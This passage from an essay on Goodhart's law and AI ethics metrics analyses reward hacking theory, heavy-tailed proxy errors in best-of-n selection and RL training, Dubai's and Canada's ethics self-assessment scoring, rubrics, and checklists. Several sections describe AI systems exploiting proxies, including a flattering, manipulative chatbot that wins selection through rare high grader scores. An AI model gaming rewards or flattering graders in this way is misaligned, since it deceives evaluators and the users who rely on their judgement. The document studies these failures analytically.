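A designer might hope to avoid this problem by choosing a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change in a system's behaviour can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

They illustrate this with a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. Rewarding the robot for only the attic and bedroom is safe, since it can never gain reward by doing less cleaning overall. Rewarding it for only the attic is unsafe, because it would earn more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out only if all of them together matter no more than any single thing left in. An ethics checklist that covers a few big principles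 and omits dozens of smaller concerns could easily fail that test.

Skalse and colleagues then prove that if a system can choose among all possible behaviours, including random mixtures of them, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. The first gives every behaviour the same score, so it is useless. The second ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, so it is in effect the true reward.

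The simplest version of the proof uses a weighted coin. Suppose a robot flips a coin to choose between the best possible behaviour and the worst. Its designer can get any level of performance in between by changing the coin's weighting. Any other behaviour therefore ties with one weighting under the proxy and with one under the true reward. If those weightings differ, a weighting halfway between them beats the behaviour on one measure and loses on the other, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is unhackable only if the two weightings are the same for every behaviour, which means that it ranks all behaviours as the true reward does.

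Skalse and colleagues also show that a useful unhackable proxy always exists when the list of behaviours is fixed and finite, although finding it may require knowing the true reward. They acknowledge that their definition is strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only counterexample is a behaviour that training would never find. A hackable proxy may therefore never lead to actual hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under some ordinary starting behaviour, such as typical human driving.

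### Why rare errors matter so much

The harm from heavy optimisation depends largely on how often the proxy is badly wrong. If its errors follow a normal distribution, one that is five standard deviations too high occurs only about once in 3.5 million cases. Huge errors are much more common under a power law, because doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by the same factor however large the error already is. Such a distribution has what statisticians call a heavy tail.

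A very high score can come from an excellent system or from a very large error. If large errors are rare enough, the score remains good evidence of quality. But safety and fairness have upper limits, so if the errors have a heavy tail, scores above a certain point are almost certainly due to error and carry hardly any information about quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law "weak" when further optimisation is useless for the goal and "strong" when it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a "benign" form, in which the score gradually stops distinguishing among the top candidates but the goal keeps improving. Normally distributed errors usually produce the benign form.

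Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens in best-of-n sampling when the true reward has an upper limit:

| Errors in the proxy | Value of the chosen answer as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps improving |
| Laplace (a somewhat heavier tail) | Improves, then levels off |
| Power law | Returns to that of an average answer, after any early gain |
| Normal, but largest for the worst answers | Can end up below that of a random answer |

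El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate how selective one can safely be. If the errors have heavy tails and the correlation between score and goal is ρ, they advise choosing at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates. For a correlation of 0.9, that is nearly half of them. For 0.99 it is 14%, and choosing only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The estimate comes from calculations that assume small errors, so it is of little use for a correlation as low as 0.6. It is also far too strict for normally distributed errors, where a score with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until one selects about one candidate in 50 billion.

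The last row of the table is the most worrying for ethics. If graders give well-behaved chatbots steady marks, but give a flattering, manipulative chatbot mostly low marks and occasionally a superb one, the very highest marks in a large enough sample will go mostly to the manipulative chatbot. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that ever harsher selection can make the goal worse without limit, even when the errors average zero and have the same modest variance at every level of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a case where large errors go with low values of the goal and a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. We therefore can't use the tail to predict how selection will affect the goal unless we know something about which systems the errors favour.

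A small trial may not reveal this. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) considers right answers that score higher on average and wrong answers whose scores are more spread out, both normally distributed. Picking the highest-scoring answer helps with two candidates, because the higher average matters most, but with very many the spread matters most and the answer picked tends to be wrong. If D is the difference in averages and S the difference in standard deviations, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly n = exp(D²/2S²). With D at 1 point and S at 0.3, that is about 260 candidates, but with S at 0.4 it is only 23.

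Real reward models have mostly done better than the worst cases. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 candidate answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the four top-scoring answers were right at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in coding, and in one of them, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points compared with taking a single answer. An ordinary measure of how well a model ranks answers predicted these failures about as well as their check on the top scores.

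Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, also found that the errors of the reward models they tested were consistent with light tails. They studied reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence, which developers commonly use to keep a model close to its starting point. They prove that loosening the penalty can bring large real gains if the errors are light-tailed, but that if the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can earn unlimited reward while being no better than the original. Best-of-n sampling seems safer in this respect, since *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that it avoids the severe form of this failure as long as the tails are not too heavy.

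This is encouraging, but the tasks in Gui and colleagues' study have answers that a program can check, and most ethical questions don't. The study also shows that the result of choosing the best of n candidates depends mainly on the top 1/n of scores, so a test with 32 candidates cannot show what would happen with 1,000.

### Is the law overstated?

Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, that any measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, is too strong. The newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* says it "can't be right", and points out that Goodhart himself advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting. A vaccination programme can aim to reduce smallpox cases, and the number of cases remains a good measure of smallpox. On this view, the law applies only to indirect measures, and the fault in teaching to the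 test is that the test examines the wrong thing.

One reader replied that nobody can count smallpox cases, only detected or reported ones, and that an official could lower that number by testing fewer people. Another doubted that 2% inflation still goes with a good economy as reliably as it did before central banks aimed for it. Both replies are fair, but they don't make the slogan true. A smallpox count with honest reporting can remain a good measure through decades as a target. The score in the example with 20 models was also still worth using after it became the basis for a choice.

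Errors in a proxy can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can stall on mediocre answers that a model already gives often, because each small reward makes those answers more common. If a proxy wrongly scores them as bad, the model can move past them, and the true reward then rises faster than it would if developers trained on the true reward itself. The proof covers a simplified setting. Whether a given error helps depends on the starting model and the training method, so counting a proxy's errors is not enough to judge it.

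The objection is weaker for ethics than for smallpox, because fairness and honesty can't be counted directly, as smallpox cases can. Nearly every ethics score is an indirect measure, the kind Goodhart described. His own, more cautious wording fits the evidence well.

### When a proxy holds up

A proxy is most likely to keep tracking the value after it becomes a target if the easiest way to improve the proxy is to improve the value. Manheim advises designers to work out how the measured quantity affects the goal, or how the goal affects the quantity, before they attach rewards to the measure. A company can reduce the recorded number of customers whose data leaks by protecting the data, though it could also do so by no longer looking for leaks. It can lengthen its privacy policy without protecting anyone. It also helps if the people being evaluated don't produce the figures. Another reader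 of the newsletter post noted that obvious problems would arise if a central bank compiled the inflation statistics that others used to judge it.

A proxy's errors should be small, rarely extreme, and no larger for bad systems than for good ones. Evaluators need to check this under roughly the conditions in which they will use the score. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressure it will face, but denies that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always does damage. A correlation between the score and the value across today's chatbots is reasonable evidence for using the score to choose among them, but not among later chatbots trained to raise it.

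Limiting the optimisation pressure works even for crude proxies, at least in theory. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves "Goldilocks' law": however little information a proxy carries about the true reward, some proxy can still improve on present performance if the system pursuing it is limited enough. In practice, the right limit is hard to find. Gao and colleagues could see the peak in their experiment because they had the gold score, but a developer who needs a proxy for honesty has no such score to check against.

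All of this assumes there is one value to track. Manheim notes that a committee whose members have incompatible goals may be unable to find a measure that correlates with all of them. If half of a hospital's committee wants a chatbot that never discusses drug doses and the other half wants one that answers every nurse's question about them, any target refusal rate they set will move the chatbot away from what some members want.

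## How does an ethics questionnaire become a percentage?

The governments of Dubai and Canada both publish questionnaires that turn answers about an AI system into a percentage, with scoring rules detailed enough to work through by hand. Dubai's percentage stands for how ethical a system is, so a high score is good, while Canada's stands for how much harm a system could do, so a high score brings stricter requirements. In both places, the people who build or run the system supply the answers, and some answers affect the score far more than others. This gives them an incentive to shade the answers that count most, though it doesn't show that anyone has done so.

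### What "Partial" is worth in Dubai

Smart Dubai's *AI System Ethics Self-Assessment Tool* dates from January 2019 and is still online, now under the city's Digital Dubai Office. It covers fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability. A team first classifies its system's decisions as non-significant, significant or critical, which determines the guidelines that apply. It then rates its own performance on each guideline as "Full", "Partial", "None" or "Not applicable". The tool is voluntary, and nobody checks the answers.

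Smart Dubai gives 1 point for "Full", 0.7 for "Partial" and 0 for the other two answers. Guidelines that tell a team what it "should" do have more weight than those it "should consider". If w is a guideline's weight and p is the points for the answer, then

score = 100 × Σwp / Σw,

which is the weighted points earned as a percentage of the weighted points available. Smart Dubai calls a score above 70% decent and one from 50% to 70% moderate. Below 50%, it wants the team to do more before the project goes ahead.

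A team that answers "Partial" throughout has p = 0.7 for every guideline, so the weights cancel out and the score is 70%, however many guidelines apply. This is the top of the moderate band. Changing one answer to "Full", even on the easiest guideline, raises the system's rating to decent. The table shows some other results for 20 guidelines of equal weight.

| Answers | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
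| 20 Partial | 70% | Moderate |
| 19 Partial, 1 Full | 71.5% | Decent |
| 14 Full, 6 None | 70% | Moderate |
| 15 Partial, 5 None | 52.5% | Moderate |
| 10 Full, 10 None | 50% | Moderate |

Much of this comes from scoring "Partial" as 0.7. If it earned 0.5, a form with only "Partial" answers would score 50%, at the bottom of the moderate band.

The rule also rewards starting work more than finishing it, because going from "None" to "Partial" earns 0.7 and going from "Partial" to "Full" earns only 0.3. If a team has time either to meet ten of the 20 guidelines fully or to get halfway on all of them, the first plan scores 50% and the second 70%. The second may well be the better plan, since basic precautions against every common failure could prevent more harm than perfect precautions against half of them. But an appeals process with a form to fill in and nobody to read it can also earn 0.7,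 even though it does very little for customers.

As the rule is written, the type of decision determines which guidelines count, so a guideline that a team marks "Not applicable" seems to stay in the total and earn no points. If three of the 20 guidelines don't fit a system and the team fully meets the other 17, it scores 85%. If the team had answered "Partial" for those three, it would have scored 95.5% and would not have had to write the explanation that "Not applicable" requires.

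Smart Dubai warns that 100% "does NOT mean a system is fully ethical". It means only that the system meets a minimal set of guidelines for its type of decision, so two systems with the same score may have been assessed against different guidelines. The results page also has alerts, which name any highly recommended guideline on which the team took no measures. These are useful because a system with 19 "Full" answers and one "None" still scores 95%, and an alert can identify the guideline the team neglected. Alerts won't help much when every answer is "Partial", though, because the team has then taken some measures on every guideline.

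The results that organisations report may not include the alerts. In Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit*, the public utility reports an average of 89.95% across 13 uses of AI, from solar power forecasting to a virtual assistant. A team gets almost exactly that score by answering "Full" to two-thirds of equally weighted guidelines and "Partial" to the rest, or by answering "Full" to nine-tenths and doing nothing about the last tenth. Customers might feel quite differently about those two systems, especially if the neglected guidelines concerned fairness.

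DEWA also set a minimum score for calling an AI project successful, though the announcement doesn't give the figure. This turns the score from a proxy into a target. Projects that fall short get a closer inspection to find and fix the problem, which is a reasonable use of a rough score. But it gives teams a reason to judge themselves generously, since strict answers make an inspection more likely. The announcement contains no evidence that DEWA's teams inflated their answers, but inspecting a few high-scoring projects as well would help DEWA check.

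### One point in Canada

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions about people, such as who qualifies for a benefit or a permit. The current version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 mitigation questions worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026. The risk questions cover matters such as the system's purpose, its data and its possible effects on people's rights and health. The mitigation questions cover what the department does about the risks, such as keeping an audit trail or consulting the people affected.

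If R is the risk score and M the mitigation score, the final score is

- R, if M is below 80% of 77
- 0.85R, if M is 80% of 77 or more.

The final score as a percentage of 169 gives the impact level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs 62 mitigation points to earn the deduction. For a system with a risk score of 90, the 62nd point makes a great deal of difference:

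| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 90 | 76.5 |
| Percentage | 53% | 45% |
| Impact level | III (high) | II (moderate) |
| Final decision | A human must make it | The system may make it alone |
| Approval to operate | Head of the department | None |
| Staff training | Documentation and courses | Documentation only |

The duties in the table come from the April 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. At Level III, a department must publish a plain-language description of the system as well as the notice required at Level II. The Secretariat has since reviewed the directive, and its draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have a senior official approve Level II systems too and let staff override them, but would still require a human to make the final decision only from Level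 III upwards. The 2026 page also lists human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

So a single point can decide whether a person has to look at a refused application. Most of the other mitigation points don't change the level. A department with 30 gets the same deduction as one with none, and a department with 77 gets the same as one with 62. A department with 55 or 60 points has the strongest incentive to find a few more, and the easiest ones to earn may not address the system's main danger. A log of software versions is useful, for example, but it does little for refugees if the main problem is that the model treats them unfairly. A department can also forgo all ten points for consultation and still get the deduction, because the remaining questions are worth 67. The directive separately requires departments to consult their lawyers.

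The deduction has less effect than this example may suggest, because it lowers the level only for systems whose risk score is slightly above a boundary, roughly 44 to 49, 86 to 99 or 128 to 149. It never lowers a system by more than one level, and a system with 150 or more risk points stays at Level IV whatever the department does. A department that answers truthfully also has to do real work to earn 80% of the mitigation points. A deduction that grew with every mitigation point would remove the jump at 62, although there would still be boundaries between levels.

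### When nobody knows the answer

Departments that don't know the answer to a question must "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for the mitigation questions, since a team that can't tell whether its system keeps an audit trail gets no credit for one. But for the risk questions, the rule treats an unknown risk as a small one. A department that doesn't know how long the effects of a wrong decision would last must answer that they will probably be brief.

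If the team behind the system with 90 risk points doesn't know the answers to questions that account for six of those points above the minimum, the score falls to 84, or just under 50%, and the system is at Level II without any mitigation. A team that found out the answers would have put the same system at Level III. The instruction therefore gives departments a reason not to find out the answers.

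There is a reasonable argument for not scoring every unknown answer as the worst case early in a project. Departments first complete the form at the beginning of the design phase, when much is still undecided, and worst-case scoring would put many ordinary projects at a high impact level. They complete it again before the system goes live, when far fewer answers should be unknown. The mitigation questions also change between the two stages. In the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a department says at the design stage whether it *will* test its data for bias, and at the second stage whether it has a process for doing so. The first mitigation score can therefore be based largely on promises, which makes the second form more reliable.

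The 2025 wording also adds "Unsure" as an answer to several questions, including whether the training data has biases that could lead to discrimination. A department that chooses it must explain why. This is better than making the department guess, but how much it reduces the incentive to stay ignorant depends on the points. If "Unsure" scores as high as "Yes", a department gains nothing by not knowing, but if it scores zero, the incentive remains.

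### What a real form looks like

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the points add up in practice. The department pays unemployment benefits and recalculates claims about 300,000 times a year because of new information. It planned to use a machine-learning model to predict whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that staff could close the unchanged cases and concentrate on the rest. The system scored 30 risk points on an older version of the questionnaire, so it was rated Level I.

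Of those 30 points, 18 came from questions about data. The system got four points for using personal information, four for combining several sources and four for connecting to other computer systems. Five questions about how much the decisions could affect rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment added only one point each, because the team chose "Little to no impact" every time. The current version still allows slightly more points for data (up to 55) than for the whole section on impact (up to 52).

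In its answer on economic interests, the team explained that the model correctly identifies 90% of claims with no change, and that in the worst case it would leave someone's benefit unchanged when they were owed more. Many people who have lost their jobs would call that more than a little impact. The team also answered "No" when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable. These answers have some basis, since staff check a random selection of the closed cases by hand and recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. But another team could easily have chosen "Moderate impact" for the same system, which would have raised the score.

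The form also asks for reasons, but these don't affect the score, however carefully they are written. The team used the same paragraph to explain its answers on how lasting the effects would be, on rights and on equality. That paragraph describes how the model will reduce the backlog and doesn't mention rights or equality. The team may have been in a hurry or misunderstood the question, and the repetition isn't evidence of gaming.

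An outside expert might have objected, because the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to begin by checking the department's answers against the evidence and confirming the impact level. But Level I systems don't need peer review, while Levels II and III need at least one expert and Level IV at least two. A department that underestimates its system's risks enough to get a Level I rating therefore avoids the review most likely to catch the mistake.

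### What these tools have achieved

Anyone can make these criticisms of the unemployment system because Canada publishes its completed forms, including the answers, the points and the repeated paragraph. A department that kept its reasoning in an internal memo might have reasoned just as poorly, and outsiders would not have known.

Publishing the assessments has at least helped lawyers learn how one immigration system categorises applicants. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, counted 22 published assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department. They are the immigration lawyer William Tao's main public source on systems that help process his clients' applications. Tao, who had criticised the assessments, was surprised to find that the one for a youth work-permit system came with an extra document analysing the system's effects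 by gender and age. Lawyers had requested such documents before with little success. From this one they learned that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the system categorises applicants.

The Secretariat also keeps changing the questionnaire. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists three earlier reviews since 2020, the third of which added questions about people with disabilities. The fourth proposed asking whether a system's variables might be stand-ins for protected characteristics such as race, and having a senior official confirm in writing that each system complies with the directive. Some of the changes make answers harder to slant because they leave less, though still something, to interpretation. The unemployment team had to judge whether its clients were "particularly vulnerable", but the 2025 wording asks whether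 the programme serves "equity denied groups" and, if so, which ones.

The evidence from Dubai is thinner. *U4SSC Case study Dubai, United Arab Emirates*, published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that the city's Roads and Transport Authority made the toolkit compulsory for all its AI systems. The authority used the questionnaire on 15 projects and found ethical shortcomings it had previously overlooked. Its staff also felt that they understood transparency and accountability better afterwards. The case study gives no examples of the shortcomings and doesn't describe what the authority did about them, so it's hard to know how serious they were. I still expect a list of specific questions to reveal problems that a busy engineering team had missed.

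In both countries, the gains that people report came from reading and answering the questions, or from publishing the answers. Tao learned nothing from the percentage. Canada does use the number to match the strictness of the rules to the size of the risk. Without it, each department would have to argue about which duties applied to its own system, and would probably argue for fewer. Dubai's number serves no such purpose unless an organisation like DEWA decides to use it that way.

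The Canadian and Dubai tools, and a similar one from a university in Ghana, all base their ratings on self-assessment. Kaye argues that such ratings can add to the risk when people miscalculate or misread them, especially if the guidance is poor. People may then believe that a tool has achieved something it hasn't. Kaye gives no example of a department harmed by trusting its score. But Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the Canadian assessments, acknowledged to the World Privacy Forum that their quality varies. IT departments often completed the early ones alone, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff may be ill-equipped to judge effects on human rights. If the result depends on who fills in the form, the score is unreliable even when nobody tries to game it.

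### Can a better rubric remove the subjectivity?

One response is to have trained raters, rather than the system's owners, do the scoring with a more exact rubric (a list of grading criteria). In *EEFA*, Pallikala and Hariprasad (2026) propose one for AI agents. Raters watch what an agent does in test scenarios and mark it 0, 1 or 2 on each of 21 criteria, such as whether it asks for confirmation before an irreversible step. They must base each mark on observed behaviour, not the agent's stated intentions, and briefly note the evidence. This improves on asking a team to describe its own work as "Full" or "Partial".

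The marks within each of five areas become a score out of 10, and a weighted average of those scores gives the total. Respect for the user's control and avoidance of harm count for 25% each, honesty for 20%, and privacy and accountability for 15% each. An agent with a 1 on every criterion scores 5 out of 10, so middling behaviour doesn't look as good as it does under Dubai's scoring. But high marks elsewhere can still offset a terrible one. Suppose an agent gets full marks on everything except refusing directly harmful requests, where it gets 0. Harm avoidance has four criteria, so the agent scores 7.5 in that area and 9.4 overall. Pallikala and Hariprasad want evaluators to report the evidence alongside the score, which would reveal the failure only to people who read the evidence.

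They answer the objection that ethics is too subjective to measure reliably by arguing that reliability is "a property of a well-specified rubric, not of the construct itself". This is partly right, since clear criteria often do bring raters closer together. Two raters who disagree about whether an agent "respects privacy" may agree completely about whether it opened a file it didn't need.

Pallikala and Hariprasad acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether these criteria do so. Some of the instructions seem likely to make raters disagree. An agent gets 0 if it leaves no usable evidence, but raters who lack evidence are also supposed to record their uncertainty, so two careful raters could treat the same missing log differently. A mark of 1 covers both inconsistent behaviour and good behaviour that came only after a prompt, which are rather different faults.

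The plan is for two trained raters to reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.70. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both raters gave a 2 in 70% of cases, a 1 in 20% and a 0 in 10%, they would agree 54% of the time by chance and would need to agree about 86% of the time to reach 0.70. That is a demanding standard. The experts who reviewed 445 benchmarks for Bean and colleagues averaged 0.524 on a similar scale, and coding published papers is arguably easier than judging whether an agent acted proportionately. The planned agreement test has the raters score the documentation of six existing benchmarks, so a good result would be weak evidence that they agree when they watch an agent at work.

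Perfect agreement between raters would answer only half of the worry about subjectivity. Suppose an agent arranging a meeting reads a colleague's private message to find out when the colleague is free. One rater thinks this is a sensible shortcut and another thinks it's an intrusion. If the rubric's designers added a rule that opening any message not named in the task scores 0, both raters would give the same mark every time, but they would still disagree about whether the agent did anything wrong. The designers would have made that judgement for them, much as they chose to give privacy 15% of the total and harm avoidance 25%. Pallikala and Hariprasad describe the weights as a design choice and accept that ethical judgements can depend on the setting, the jurisdiction and what users expect. A hospital and an advertising agency could each apply the rubric with perfect reliability and still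 have good reason to want a different one.

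## Do ethics checklists make people think or tick boxes?

An ethics checklist can be useful without a point score if people think about the questions before they answer. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Anyone submitting a paper to the field's main conferences must complete the Responsible NLP Checklist, and in 2025 the organisers of one of them, EMNLP, published the forms of accepted papers. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 answers to 23 questions on the forms for 3,214 papers.

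The questions are about research papers, not AI systems in use. For example, authors say whether their paper discusses its risks or credits the people who made its data. A perfect form is no evidence that a chatbot built on the research is safe. But the forms show how people answer ethics questions when they are required to and mainly want to publish a paper.

Authors who answer "Yes" must cite the section of the paper that addresses the question, and those who answer "No" must give a reason. "N/A" (not applicable) requires nothing further.

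### How careless were the authors?

Jinnath and Zhao report that 44.9% of the reasons for answering "No" were poor. They counted the words in the reasons for 2,074 "No" answers from the conference's main track and treated more than ten words as adequate. Only 213 reasons (about 10%) were empty, and those are clear failures. Another 721 (about 35%) were merely short, with one to ten words.

A short explanation can be a good one. Jinnath and Zhao give an example of a proper explanation for not discussing the licence of some data or code: "The artifacts are used with their original license." Their own method would class it as poor because it is only eight words long. They acknowledge that word count is a basic measure and that a ten-word explanation could be adequate.

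Jinnath and Zhao also conclude that 53% of authors dismissed the risks of their work, because they did not answer "Yes" to a single question, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Jinnath and Zhao don't state whether the 53% includes "N/A" answers, but it probably does, because they counted only 223 "No" answers with or without a reason, about 12% of the 1,809 main-track papers. If so, most of these authors answered "N/A", the only answer they didn't have to justify.

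"Dismissed" is too strong for some of them. An author who answers "No" admits that the paper doesn't discuss risks, but doesn't claim that there are none. Some papers, such as one on Old Norse grammar, may not have much to discuss. Some authors who answered "Yes" cited a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses. Jinnath and Zhao left a systematic check of the "Yes" answers to future work, so their harshest figure about reasons concerns authors who were at least candid enough to answer "No".

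Some forms contain contradictory answers. An author might report that the study used no human participants, then answer "Yes" when asked whether an ethics board had approved collecting data from them. The paper's abstract gives the share of such forms as 6%, but the detailed results give 281 forms in the main track, or 15.5%, and 18.1% in Findings, the conference's other track. The higher figures are probably better to use, since the paper breaks them down by type of question. In 171 of the 281 forms, the contradiction involved "scientific artifacts", a term that covers code, datasets and models. An author who doesn't think of a borrowed dataset as an artifact could make this mistake in good faith, though rereading the form would usually have revealed it.

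Jinnath and Zhao recommend switching off the detailed questions whenever an author says that a topic doesn't apply. This would save reviewers some confusion and eliminate contradictions. But it wouldn't make anyone more careful, and readers would lose one of the few signs that a form was filled out carelessly.

### Would a minimum word count help?

They also recommend a minimum word count for reasons. This would make length a target, with the same risk as making companies publish long fairness reports.

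If the form rejected any reason of ten words or fewer, an author who would have written "Not applicable to our work" could instead write "This question does not apply to our work because our work does not involve it", which has 15 words but no more information. The author with the eight-word answer about licences would have to pad it. Jinnath and Zhao mention ConfReady, an AI tool that helps authors draft checklist answers and would make longer ones take hardly any more effort. If someone repeated the study the following year, the share of poor reasons would fall from 44.9% to zero by definition, whether or not anybody had thought harder.

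The rule might still do some good. A few authors who have to write a second sentence may notice that they have nothing to put in it, and go back to the paper. Conference organisers could test this by giving a random half of authors a form with the minimum, then asking readers who don't know which form was used to grade the reasons. Refusing only empty answers seems safer, since an empty answer can't be a good one.

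Jinnath and Zhao also want reviewers to look more closely at papers that don't discuss risks. This is harder to game than a word count because a person judges what the author wrote. But if only a "No" attracts scrutiny, more authors will answer "Yes" and cite whichever section comes closest. Reviewers, who are already short of time, would also need to check some of the "Yes" answers.

### Do more ticks get a paper accepted?

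*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) studied an earlier checklist, which asked whether papers included the information others would need to repeat the work. The study used the forms for 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021, including rejected papers. Papers with more "Yes" answers generally had a higher acceptance rate.

Careful researchers tend both to report more details and to write better papers, which alone would produce the link between "Yes" answers and acceptance, even if ticking "Yes" had no effect. Reviewers could also see the answers, so many ticks may have impressed some of them. A third possibility is that the checklist reminded some authors to add information that improved their papers. In that case the checklist worked as intended, and an author who ticked the box without adding the information would have gained nothing.

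The best clue comes from the 664 forms with "Yes" in every box. The conferences accepted these papers less often than average, by 3 to 10 percentage points depending on the conference. If reviewers had been rewarding ticks, these papers should have done best. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked everything because it was the quickest way to complete a compulsory form. They infer that reviewers judged the papers themselves, which is reasonable, although ticks could still have had a small effect on other papers.

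A check at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, shows how inaccurate self-reports can be. In 2019, authors said their code was available for 38.8% of submissions. The figure fell to 27.7% when counting only submissions where at least one reviewer had checked. Whether a link to code exists is a much simpler question than whether authors have considered their paper's risks.

The earlier checklist may still have improved papers. Before it existed, researchers had checked 50 papers from 2018 by hand for ten items, and eight of those items were more common in accepted papers afterwards. Some of this rise may be because the later figures came from authors' own claims instead of hand checks. About 77% of reviewers found the checklist answers at least somewhat useful, so even an imperfect form apparently helped them navigate a paper.

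### What happens in companies

A researcher fills in the form once per paper, but a company can build a checklist into months of work on a product. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies (*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*).

The practitioners described relying on whoever cared enough to speak up. One felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" because no stage of a project invited anyone to raise concerns, and others worried that speaking up could hurt their careers. A checklist could make it easier, because an engineer who asks whether a product will work for disabled users would be following a list the company has told everyone to use, rather than holding up the launch out of personal conviction.

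Some practitioners also feared that teams would do the minimum. One warned that any item about whether a team had met a certain number of things would be "easy to game". Madaio and colleagues therefore left out numerical thresholds. Instead, they tell teams to "scrutinize" a system's purpose for possible harms and to define their own fairness criteria. Teams then have no number to aim for, but they can still write that they scrutinised the purpose and found no concerns. Madaio and colleagues also matched the items to "pause points", moments when a team already stops to take stock.

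Others were more relaxed about targets. One practitioner thought that if a company establishes a process, "people will optimize for it and good things will happen". This is partly right, because people at a company do tend to neglect whatever isn't part of an official process, as another participant pointed out. But they may optimise for completing the form rather than for fairness.

The study mostly records what people expected from a checklist before they had used it. In a later study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked at how 13 practitioners would adapt the same checklist to their own products. Three of them had already used it. Adapting the checklist took effort that employers rarely valued, but it could help a team agree on what they meant by fairness. A form that needed no adapting would save time partly by removing the discussion about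 what fairness means.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, published from 2019 to August 2025. Early studies seldom found fairness checklists in daily use, while more recent ones describe teams that customise the items and fit them into their existing tools. But more than 120 of the studies report that companies give this kind of work lower priority than building and launching products. Practitioners in several studies feared that, without enough time and staff, their reviews would become "check-the-box" exercises.

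Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up the committees and paperwork that a regulator expects but otherwise carries on as before. They point to legal research on workplace discrimination, where vague laws encouraged employers to adopt formal procedures that courts then accepted as evidence of proper care. If courts treated a completed ethics checklist the same way, it would protect the company even if it protected no one else.

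This literature explains well why people skip or rush through questions, but it can't establish whether checklists lead to fairer products. Only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than most of their colleagues do. The review also found little research on generative AI.

### Lessons from the operating theatre

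Hospitals record harm to patients, so researchers can test whether a surgical checklist reduces harm, as well as whether staff complete it. Surgery has also inspired some writers of AI checklists. One widely known AI checklist drew on the writing of Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped run the most famous trial of a surgical checklist.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes that trial, which took place at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Staff used a 19-item list at set moments during each operation. They confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation, counted instruments and sponges, and introduced themselves by name. Deaths fell by almost half.

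Ontario later made surgical checklists mandatory. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with the three months after.

| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | Over 100,000 operations in each period |
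| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

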